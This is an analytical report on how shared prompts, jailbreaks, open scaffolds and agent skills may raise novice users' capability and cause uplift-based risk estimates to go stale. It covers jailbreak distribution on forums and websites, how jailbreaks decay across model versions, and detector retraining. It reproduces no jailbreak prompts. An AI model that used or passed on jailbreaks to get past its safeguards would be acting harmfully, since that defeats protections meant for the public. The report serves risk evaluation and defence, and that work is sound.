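# How shared prompts, jailbreaks and open agent frameworks raise the skill of novice AI users, and what this does to risk estimates

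## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run them, often before a model is released. Many test the model alone, while *uplift studies* test people using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI system and how they perform it from a baseline, such as internet access without AI. The difference is called *uplift*. The people in these studies are often novices, partly because developers' safety frameworks define some of their thresholds by what a novice could do. If novices with the model do little better than novices without it, the developer has a reason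 to think that the model gives untrained people little help.

One objection to this reasoning is that its results go out of date. Users find out how to get more from a model and publish what they learn as prompts, jailbreaks and free software. Untrained people pick these up and get better at using the model, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Evaluators, think-tank analysts and forum commenters have each contributed parts of this objection, and some parts are better supported than others.

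### One model, two operators

Suppose that Ana and Ben, neither of whom knows much about servers, ask the same model to help repair a broken one. Ana types a plain request into a chat window, copies out the command it gives her, meets an error and gives up after a few rounds. Ben starts from a prompt that other people have tested on similar faults, and he runs the model inside a program that lets it issue commands, read the results and try again. Ben may well succeed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) states that a setup that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler setup. Ana's failure is therefore only weak evidence that Ben would fail too, although her success would have shown that the model could do the job.

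The difference between them is *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, tools such as a command line, several attempts from which the user keeps the best, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's answers. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, is also an elicitation technique. Ben's program is a *scaffold* (also called an agent framework), which is software around a model that lets it use tools, plan and act over many steps. OpenAI uses the word *harness* for the scaffold and the prompts together.

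A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model answer a request its safeguards should refuse. Unlike the rest, it removes a refusal without adding competence, whereas a good scaffold adds competence and may leave every safeguard in place. Which one a user needs depends on whether the model refuses the request or answers it badly. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found that leading models of the time mostly complied with realistic requests for cybersecurity assistance but answered them with only moderate accuracy. A jailbreak would have helped little with those requests, because the models already answered most of them.

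Evaluators can test at Ana's level or far above Ben's. In a *naive protocol*, the operator gets the model and plain instructions, but no expert prompts, tools or coaching. In *expert elicitation*, skilled people try to get the best performance they can from the model. AISI warns that without such techniques, evaluators may significantly underestimate what a model can achieve and what skilled or malicious users could do with it.

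### What a novice lacks

The word *novice* covers several kinds of inexperience. A novice may lack knowledge of the subject, such as how networks or cells work, skill with AI, such as how to choose a scaffold or notice when a model has gone wrong, or the ability to carry out the work by hand. A professional hacker who has never used a language model is a novice with AI but not in hacking, and an engineer who builds AI agents may know no virology. Two studies of "novices" may therefore have tested quite different people.

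Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which might show up as a better written plan, from "real" uplift, in which an untrained person becomes able to perform a complex procedure competently. They hold that in biology lack of skill is more often the barrier than lack of knowledge. In an early version of their study, the model often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, which anyone who knew the machine would have ignored. Their pilot also shows how hard it is to separate laboratory skill from skill in using AI. The ten participants had no laboratory experience, but when one of them got stuck an expert offered help, sometimes with the wording of a further prompt. Because of this coaching, the pilot did not test wholly naive use of AI.

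Shared know-how supplies some of these better than others. A forum post about prompting gives users skill with AI. A prompt that a specialist wrote may also include some subject knowledge, and a scaffold can carry out the steps itself when the work is done on a computer. But nothing a user downloads improves their manual skill.

The skills also depend on one another. AISI points out that an operator uses subject expertise both to write an effective prompt and to assess the output. *AI as Cognitive Amplifier* (2025) argues that the large differences between users come from subject knowledge, judgement of quality and patient refinement, so training in prompt-writing alone does little to raise a person's skill level. This is a position paper based on earlier studies of experts and novices and on observations from professional training, so it is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.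 The warning is still fair, because Ben has a borrowed prompt but may not be able to tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible.

### Distance to harm

People lack different things, so an assessment has to specify whom it is about. Carter Musheno uses the image of a ladder and a gate to explain this in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The gate is the point past which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as money, materials, staff and expertise. Hardly anyone starts from the ground, but a state or a criminal organisation already has many rungs, while a novice has few. AI adds some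 rungs but not others. It may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. The same model might therefore bring a well-equipped laboratory up to the gate and leave a novice far below it.

On this view, nobody can say whether a model is dangerous without first specifying the outcome, the actor and what the actor already has. CSIS therefore recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise includes the user's expertise among the questions an evaluator should ask.

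Evaluators define the levels of user skill on the day of the test. These levels don't account for a tested prompt or free scaffold that appears six months later, which can give novices help that they didn't have at the time and that the model didn't supply.

### The four steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. An operator's skill in elicitation changes what a given model achieves.
2. That skill spreads, through forums, prompt libraries and open-source scaffolds.
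3. Novices who receive it perform better than novices who do not.
4. So an estimate of what novices can do, if it comes from a naive protocol, becomes too low as time passes.

Step 1 is the best supported. AISI refers to research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. OpenAI cites AISI's tests on simulated networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off at the largest budget tested. However, not all of this improvement comes from skill, because a novice can buy a larger budget without learning anything. AISI also lists access to computation separately from technical ability when it describes how malicious actors differ.

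There is at least evidence of supply for step 2. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the report by Bengio and colleagues, carried by the news agency AAP, says that underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill needed for an attack. We can't tell from this how many people buy the tools or how much success they have with them. Developers also have limited means of stopping the spread. *Staged release*, a forum post about how developers make models available, says that the end user normally decides whether to put a scaffold around a model, and that preventing powerful scaffolds would be feasible but somewhat challenging.

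People who make the argument should not take step 3 for granted, as they tend to. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of a design called ReAct, with its own very simple scaffold, using the same model for all three. The public agents did noticeably worse. METR, whose staff were experienced rather than novices, concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily lower performance by accident.

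Step 4 holds only for some estimates. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a different way of testing, in which a red team (people who play the attacker) stands in for the human adversary. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists it represents and be more skilled than they are. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the team can read about it as easily as the terrorists can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) agrees that evaluators can likely outperform amateurs, and expresses doubt only about nation states. Evaluators can therefore get an upper limit on what novices can do by testing with experts. The argument still applies to estimates from naive protocols and to any estimate that nobody updates. For the latter, Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests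 as methods advance, which works while a model stays on its developer's servers. With an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, a later test may reveal the problem, but the developer cannot take the copies back.

### What the size of the error depends on

Four quantities decide how far an estimate drifts. The field has no agreed terms for them, and the names here are for convenience.

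The *gap* is the difference in success between a naive protocol and expert elicitation on the same model. If a plain request works as well as an expert's best effort, novices gain nothing from shared know-how. *Reach* is the share of novices who have obtained a piece of shared know-how by a given date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda call for something close to reach when they argue that a capability measurement is not a risk assessment until it includes how threat actors actually adopt the models.

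*Survival* is the share of shared know-how that still works after developers have updated their models and safeguards. Updates most obviously affect jailbreaks, but ordinary elicitation methods also become less effective, because AISI describes current methods as poorly transferable from one model or task to another. Survival should be higher for downloaded open-weight models, because nobody can force the person who holds a copy to update it. *Transfer* is the share of the expert's advantage that a novice gains by using the know-how. METR's trouble with borrowed agents suggests that transfer could even be negative. The quantities are multiplied together, so if any one of them is zero, the estimate does not change.

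### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that novice-based estimates go stale can mean two different things. The weak thesis is that the estimates become too low over time, by some amount and at some speed. It holds if all four quantities are above zero. In that case, evaluators need to repeat their tests and allow a margin for error. METR proposed such a margin in 2024 to cover *post-training enhancements*, techniques that improve a finished model without costly retraining, whether they came from the developer or from "malicious or reckless external actors".

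The strong thesis is that the distinction between novice and expert disappears, so an assessment that refers to novices no longer identifies a distinct group. This requires much stronger assumptions than the weaker thesis. Almost every novice would need know-how that still works and would need to get almost as much from it as an expert does, while experts stopped improving. Subject knowledge and manual skill would also have to stop mattering or be supplied with the know-how. That is conceivable for a task done entirely on a computer, but showing it for laboratory work would take a great deal of evidence.

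The distinction between novices and experts could also fade if newer models need less careful prompting. Ana's plain request would then work about as well as anything an expert could devise, even if nobody had learned anything from a forum. This would remove the mechanism that the weak thesis relies on, although an observer might take it as confirmation of the strong thesis.

### Better users or better models?

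The claim that models are improving is separate from the claim that know-how is spreading, and is the one most easily confused with it. If novices do better this year than last but are using a newer model, their improvement doesn't show that forums helped. To test that, a study has to use the same model in both years.

A METR experiment, on models now long out of date, illustrates the difference. On 195 tasks such as programming and question answering, a simple agent built on the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time. With the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023, it succeeded 30% of the time. That gain was comparable to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent. METR then worked on the prompts and tools and had the agent choose the best of several possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%,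 but the increase was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's contribution reached users as a new release, and because the model was closed, nobody on a forum could have made the same improvement. Only the last eight points resemble the gains the argument is about. They suggest a modest effect, though METR had tried a limited set of techniques without full access to the model, and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

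A bolder claim appeared in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complained that developers don't test versions of their models that have been specially trained for one dangerous task. A commenter replied that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, since people will later fine-tune it and build scaffolds for it. The former employee largely agreed, but added that companies sometimes do have specialised versions in house and do not seem to test those either. If so, part of the underestimate already exists at release and isn't caused by the spread of know-how.

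The commenter is very probably right that somebody will build a better version, but that person is likely to be an expert. The commenter offered no evidence that a novice would ever get hold of it (reach) or be able to use it (transfer).

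## How much does skill in eliciting a model matter, and does it matter less with newer models?

The gap between a naive protocol and expert elicitation limits how wrong a novice-based estimate can become. Researchers usually measure this gap by running one model on the same tasks with different prompts, scaffolds or budgets. Because they operate the model themselves, their results show how much a better setup improves performance, but not whether a novice could use it.

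One objection is that developers can train their next model to do unprompted what skilled users used to ask for. Skill in prompting should then be less of an advantage. If developers do this fast enough, the gap between skilled and novice users will close before forums and prompt libraries can do much to narrow it.

### Early measurements

In METR's experiment of March 2024, OpenAI's further training improved GPT-4's performance far more than METR's own work on the agent did. METR used four increasingly elaborate scaffolds. The simplest had a short prompt and could run code. The next used OpenAI's chat format, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The most elaborate also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. All this work raised the success rate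 by only eight points, and the rates before and after each had a margin of error of six points.

METR acknowledged that it might have underestimated how much an operator can improve a model's performance, partly because its techniques and access were limited. Its tasks also had little to do with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had probably done less to optimise GPT-4 for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which would leave more room for an operator to improve its performance on them.

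Results like these are hard to compare because eight points may mean a lot on one benchmark and little on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated amount of training computation a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.

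One of their cases concerns PaLM, a language model that Google trained in several sizes. Other researchers had given it a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which contains a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning for the model to imitate. Adding this prompt to the 62-billion-parameter version improved results on a set of school mathematics problems more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version would have. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so their training computation was proportional to their size. The prompt therefore had about the same effect as increasing training computation ninefold (540/62), without any further training.

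Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the work, published a web summary with the same title that gives the range as 5 to 20 times in the headline and 5 to 30 times in the text. The gains are often narrow, so a gain of 20 does not make a model equivalent to one with twenty times the training. A model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat one with 20 times its training computation on mathematics and factual questions, but it got no better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator. The researchers also took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the techniques require fine-tuning or run the model up to a hundred times as often, so users need more than advice from a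 forum to apply them.

Chain-of-thought prompting does spread that easily, because anyone can copy a prompt. It is also the clearest case of absorption. With PaLM, the benefit usually grew with the size of the model, contrary to the objection. But when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for more recent models, they found smaller gains. Developers now sell *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step without the special prompt that users needed in 2022.

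### Scaffolds on newer models

The best-known evidence that scaffolds are losing their value comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compared two kinds of agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems. Both used the strongest model of the day. One ran it in a simple ReAct loop, in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again, and the other ran it in the best scaffold built for it outside AISI. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the scaffold brought "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

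AISI doesn't specify whether this 40% is relative or in percentage points. A relative increase would take a 40% success rate to 56%, while an increase in points would take it to 80%. Elsewhere in the report, AISI writes "percentage points" when it means them, which slightly favours the relative reading. But another result from the period shows that a gap of tens of points was possible. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

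AISI also found that, historically, a new model in a simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent, so new models were evidently slow to absorb the gains that scaffolds provided. In AISI's latest tests, the gap between simple loops and the best agents was narrowing. AISI did not conclude that scaffolds had stopped mattering, because scores might be close to the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold builders might not yet have caught up with the newest models.

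Later results on programming tasks do point towards a smaller gap. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified for *Mini-SWE-Agent*, a deliberately minimal scaffold, with a frontier model. The study suggests, but hasn't tested, that success rises with a scaffold's complexity along a flattening curve, so that the first few features bring most of the gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for use with their own models. Neither outperformed METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a very simple ReAct loop, so the commercial products apparently added little to what a basic program provides, at least on the tasks METR uses.

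In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found that a better scaffold helped smaller versions of GPT-5.4 more. The full model scored 50.5% with a scaffold that offers only a command line and 54.7% with Codex, a gain of about 4 points. The mini version gained about 12 points and the nano version about 15. With Codex, nano came within three points of the full model. Someone who can afford only a small model, or run only a small one at home, would have more reason to look for a good scaffold.

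Starace's own experiment gives the best reason to doubt that the gap is closing everywhere. He ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. He tested each model in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that made the model write a complete plan before it acted, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

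Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The three Anthropic models' results on the easier questions matched his prediction. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and only 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold still mattered for Opus, with a difference of 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet.

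The 28-point difference for Opus needs some discounting. It excludes runs that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Those two shared their tools and gave Opus almost the same advantage, so the tools may explain as much of the difference as the planning does. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and developers have built much of the habit of planning first into that mode. For GPT-5.5, the difference on the harder questions was only 6 points. These results suggest that testing with a single scaffold may give a badly wrong estimate of a strong model's ability on hard tasks. It is still unclear how large the error is for a model as people normally use it.

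A more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. Haiku did far worse on the easy questions when it had to plan everything in advance. Scaffolds also differ in which problems they solve. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 184 software issues with at least one of five scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 147 of them, and all five solved only 52. An operator who knew which scaffold suited which issue could have solved up to 37 more than with the best one alone, though some of that gain may be luck, since five attempts of any kind usually solve more issues than one. This judgement is harder to pass on than the software, since a beginner can install a scaffold in minutes and still not know when to use a different one.

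### Instructions that anyone can install

A scaffold gives a model the means to work, but it may include few instructions for the particular job. *Agent Skills* provide those instructions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates and examples, which an agent opens when it is relevant to the task. An expert writes it once and anyone can install it, so it is very close to the shared know-how in the argument.

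*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such folders help. It has 87 tasks from eight fields, each with a set of skills that people wrote for that class of problem. Reviewers rejected any skill that gave away the answer to a particular task. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, with and without the skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, which removed about a quarter of the failures. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. In the same scaffold, MiniMax M3 with skills (53.0%) did slightly better than GPT-5.5 without them (51.5%), although GPT-5.5 was far ahead when neither had skills.

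This is a large effect for a few pages of text. It is probably an overestimate, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. It is also an average, and *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that the agents did worse with the skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks.

Li and colleagues tested directly whether the models had already absorbed the know-how by asking three agents to write the instructions themselves before attempting the tasks. All three scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, sometimes the writing used up effort that the task needed, and sometimes the instructions contained errors stated with confidence. So even models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could not reliably write the kind of procedure they could use when an expert supplied it.

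It is less clear whether newer models gain less from skills. *SkillsBench* allows two comparisons between successive versions of a model in the same scaffold, and the gain shrank in one and grew in the other. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11 points and Opus 4.8 gained 8, which is consistent with the absorption objection. But MiniMax M2.7 gained 17 points and its successor M3 gained 23. M2.7 was weak enough that it may have failed to follow the instructions. If so, the gain from skills would rise as models become able to use them, and fall only later, when models no longer need them.

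Other studies compare weaker with stronger models, which is only a rough substitute for comparing older with newer ones. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found gains of 5.5 to 22 points, with larger relative gains for the smaller models in each family. Much of that gain came from agents following the skill's prescribed method, so it may reflect obedience more than ability. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports the same tendency for smaller models to gain more in several papers, but treats it as a hypothesis because the papers define gains differently and use different scaffolds. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a mobile phone agent that works from a playbook of explicit rules. The rules helped small models but did little for the most advanced ones, and in some cases made their performance worse, apparently because the rules cut out the exploration through which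 these models recover from mistakes.

By contrast, *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found that skills gave all its models roughly the same partial credit, between 5.1% and 7.4%, but stronger models were considerably more likely to turn the guidance into a fully correct result. Most harmful uses depend on a fully correct result, because an attack that is nearly right usually fails.

Task difficulty explains much of the conflict between these findings. *SKILLS* (2026), a study of telecommunications work, found that GLM-5 Turbo, the strongest model without skills, gained only 5.4 points from them overall. On the complex scenarios, however, skills added 33 points regardless of a model's initial strength. In one area where GLM-5 already succeeded every time, a skill cut its success rate by 25 points. Starace's results show the same pattern. As models improve, know-how becomes useless or even harmful on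 tasks they have mastered but stays valuable on tasks at the edge of their ability. A benchmark with mostly easy tasks will therefore show the gap closing even though it has moved to harder tasks.

All of these experiments give the agent good instructions that fit the task, which people looking for help online would first have to find. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) had agents search a large pool that contained only general-purpose skills. Claude scored only 3 points higher than with no skills, and it used a skill in only 16% of its attempts. Two weaker models, Kimi and Qwen, did slightly worse than without skills because they spent effort on instructions that didn't apply. An expert could have picked the right skill or told the models to ignore the pool. A novice in the subject may well be unable to do either, so part of the gap between novices and experts remains even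 when the know-how is publicly available.

### Money in place of skill

Experts get more out of a model partly by letting it work for longer. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models of different ages much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, though both improved. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so the cost of further progress rises steeply, though from a low level. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

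AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. Here that means the length of cyber task, in hours of human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. In a simulated network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend in progress was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

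In this case, the gap between a basic test and a thorough one is growing with newer models. An evaluator who keeps the same method and the same small budget will therefore get worse estimates over time. But the absorption objection was about skill, and a novice needs no skill to pay for a larger budget. Falling prices will make that easier, even for novices who get no help from a forum.

Spending more on a model can itself require skill. AISI could sustain the long runs only because it gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so that they could keep track of it, and a person with a bare chat window has no such tool. Skill also reduces the spending needed. In experiments for its trends report, AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cyber tasks and raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold needed only about 13% of the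 tokens that a plain one used to reach a success rate of 25%. An operator with the plain scaffold could therefore have had the same result by using nearly eight times as many tokens. At a few dollars a run, many people could afford to make up for a lack of skill in this way.

A larger computing budget doesn't help with every task. AISI found that on a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. More computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and it helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Laboratory work gives slow and noisy feedback, so a larger budget is likely to help less there than with work done on a computer. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks.

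### Why absorption cuts both ways

Suppose that beginners succeed at some task 20% of the time with one model and experts 60%, and that with its successor these rates rise to 70% and 80%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10, so shared know-how matters much less, because even perfect coaching could add only 10 points to a beginner's success rate. But beginners now succeed more often than experts did with the older model, so the smaller gap is not a reason to be less concerned.

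In the study by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified after extensive elicitation. According to *Harness Engineering*, a later frontier model scored about 74% with a deliberately minimal scaffold. The setups differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but it is fairly clear that an operator with a minimal scaffold now gets better results than specialists got in 2024 with a lot of effort.

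The objection changes the source of evaluators' error from users gaining skill to developers releasing better models. When a developer has built most of the know-how for a task into a model, a naive protocol gives nearly the right answer for that model for as long as it is in use, but evaluators can infer very little from that result about the next model. A finding that novices could not do something with last year's model is out of date once they have access to a better one, whether or not they have learned anything. This is a reason to test every new model, but not to adjust the old result, which was correct for the old model.

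Absorption also has limits that matter for dangerous tasks. Developers put most effort into the tasks their customers pay for, especially programming. In *SkillsBench*, written instructions added 11.6 points in software engineering, 18.9 in cybersecurity and 28.8 in natural science. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model's training already covers a field's procedures. There were only seven cybersecurity tasks, and none of this is evidence about weapons or attacks. Still, most of the evidence that the gap is closing comes from programming benchmarks, where absorption has probably gone furthest, so it may overstate how much the gap is closing in biology or hacking.

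Training a new model does not change the old ones. A downloaded open-weight model still has whatever elicitation gap it had at release, and a scaffold or skill that appears later can still help with it. This hardly matters for the many users who could switch to a newer model. It matters more when the newer models are closed and have better safeguards, because an older model with good instructions may then be the best that a malicious user can get. Companies train their models to answer better without special prompts, but they also train them to keep refusing some requests, so a user who is refused still depends on jailbreaks that other people have found and shared.

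## How do shared prompts and jailbreaks spread, and how long do they keep working?

Borrowing a jailbreak is much easier than inventing one. How much this helps novices depends partly on how many of them obtain the jailbreak and whether it still works when they do. Researchers have recorded when and where people posted jailbreaks and have tested whether they worked, but know much less about how many people used them.

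### Who posts jailbreaks, and where

The fullest record of how these prompts spread covers the year after ChatGPT's release, so it is now dated. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds that 7,308 accounts had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources included Reddit, the chat service Discord and websites that collect prompts. Users had marked 1,405 of the prompts, about one in eleven, as jailbreaks, and these came from 803 accounts.

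Most of the people behind those accounts were probably amateurs, since 79% of the accounts shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, but they averaged nine each, or roughly 250 in total, so the supply didn't depend on a few specialists. Criminal forums show a similar pattern of brief participation. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) describes an academic study of 163 threads about AI on 21 such forums from January to July 2025. Participants commonly shared jailbreak prompts, and 1,661 people wrote 2,264 messages, an average of fewer than 1.5 each.

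The places where people shared jailbreaks changed quickly. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together accounted for between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found. From September, websites accounted for more than 75%. Anyone can search a website without the invitation that a Discord server requires. Some sites also began to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so visitors didn't even have to copy the text. By 2026, people were finding jailbreaks on 4chan, developing them on Discord and selling them on Telegram, according to research by the monitoring group Open Measures, summarised in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*.

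### What the delays say about reach

Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small clusters over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger cluster over 208 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on what works, but their tests only weakly support this. Prompts from the small clusters succeeded 64% of the time and those from the large ones 69%, so luck and visibility may explain more of the difference in spread than effectiveness does.

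Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster that started on Discord took much longer, reaching websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. The delay was probably deliberate, because Discord users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

These lags show when jailbreaks were published and don't measure use. With a lag of 23 days, someone who looked only at websites had to wait about that long to find the jailbreak. After that, a thousand novices might have copied it on the first day, or none for a year. Estimating reach would require the number of novices who obtained the prompt and the total number of novices, and nobody counted either. The prompts collected from the Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks came from 183 accounts, while the forum had about 13,500 members. Most members evidently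 read without posting, and there is no record of what they did with the prompts.

The average is probably also too short. It excludes jailbreaks that never reached a website, and the typical small cluster appeared in only two of the 14 sources. The researchers also could not observe groups that hid successfully. They chose their Discord servers from the 20 largest that a public directory listed for ChatGPT, and secretive groups are unlikely to be listed there.

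Counting reposts would not solve the problem, because a heavily reposted jailbreak may just have a determined seller. Help Net Security's *New tutorials on underground hacking forums have roughly doubled* (2026) reports that the security company Radware analysed 8,870 posts of hacking and fraud tutorials from 24 underground forums and found only 3,034 unique tutorials. Coordinated campaigns accounted for 79% of the tutorials reposted at least ten times. The tutorials were not specifically about AI, but sellers have the same reason to promote a jailbreak.

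### How long a jailbreak lasts

One of the most effective jailbreaks in the 2023 collection stayed online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online long after it stops working. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, found that prompts from 2023 were still circulating during research that ran to July 2026, and noted that many early ones had never worked.

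To measure how long jailbreaks keep working, Shen and colleagues tested the same ones on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters and 129 from the rest. The questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, from malware to legal advice. A jailbreak counted as successful if the model answered the question.

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Plain question | Average, large clusters | Best prompt, large clusters | Average, small clusters |
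|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% |
| June | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% |

The prompts' average success rate was 98% of its March level in June and 15% in November. With the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from the large clusters (71%) worked less than a tenth of the time. A novice who found one of these prompts in October had something close to an expert's jailbreak, but a month later it hardly worked on the new version.

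An expired jailbreak could even leave users who didn't know it had expired worse off than if they had asked plainly. The November version answered 42% of the questions when the researchers asked them plainly, but only 10% when they added an old jailbreak. With some of the expired prompts, it refused to do simple arithmetic.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) concludes that updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain the changes in how the models responded, because the complexity of users' jailbreak attempts had stayed much the same.

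After the November update, three of the 129 prompts from small clusters still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while none of the 55 from large clusters did. The researchers also recovered part of the lost success with an average of fewer than ten attempts per prompt. Three prompts are too few to prove that obscure jailbreaks last longer, but it would make sense, since developers can also find jailbreaks on popular websites. If so, the jailbreaks that reach the most novices tend to stop working sooner, and multiplying average reach by average survival gives too high a figure.

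Individual prompts may stop working while the know-how behind them survives in new ones. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how fast jailbreaks as a whole change. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreak samples from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The jailbreaks had changed, but a detector trained only on the earliest ones still recognised more than 94% of the later ones. With weekly retraining on its own earlier classifications, the detector missed only about 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged just one harmless request in a thousand.

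These figures may not reflect what people sent to models, because part of the dataset is a simulation. For that part, the researchers drew prompts from archived copies of a jailbreak website in proportion to users' votes, which measure popularity on the site. They also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. Still, a developer who retrained a detector every week could, in principle, block a jailbreak after it appeared on Discord and before it reached the websites about three weeks later. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done anything like this in the first half of 2023, given how well old jailbreaks still worked on the June version.

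### Newer models

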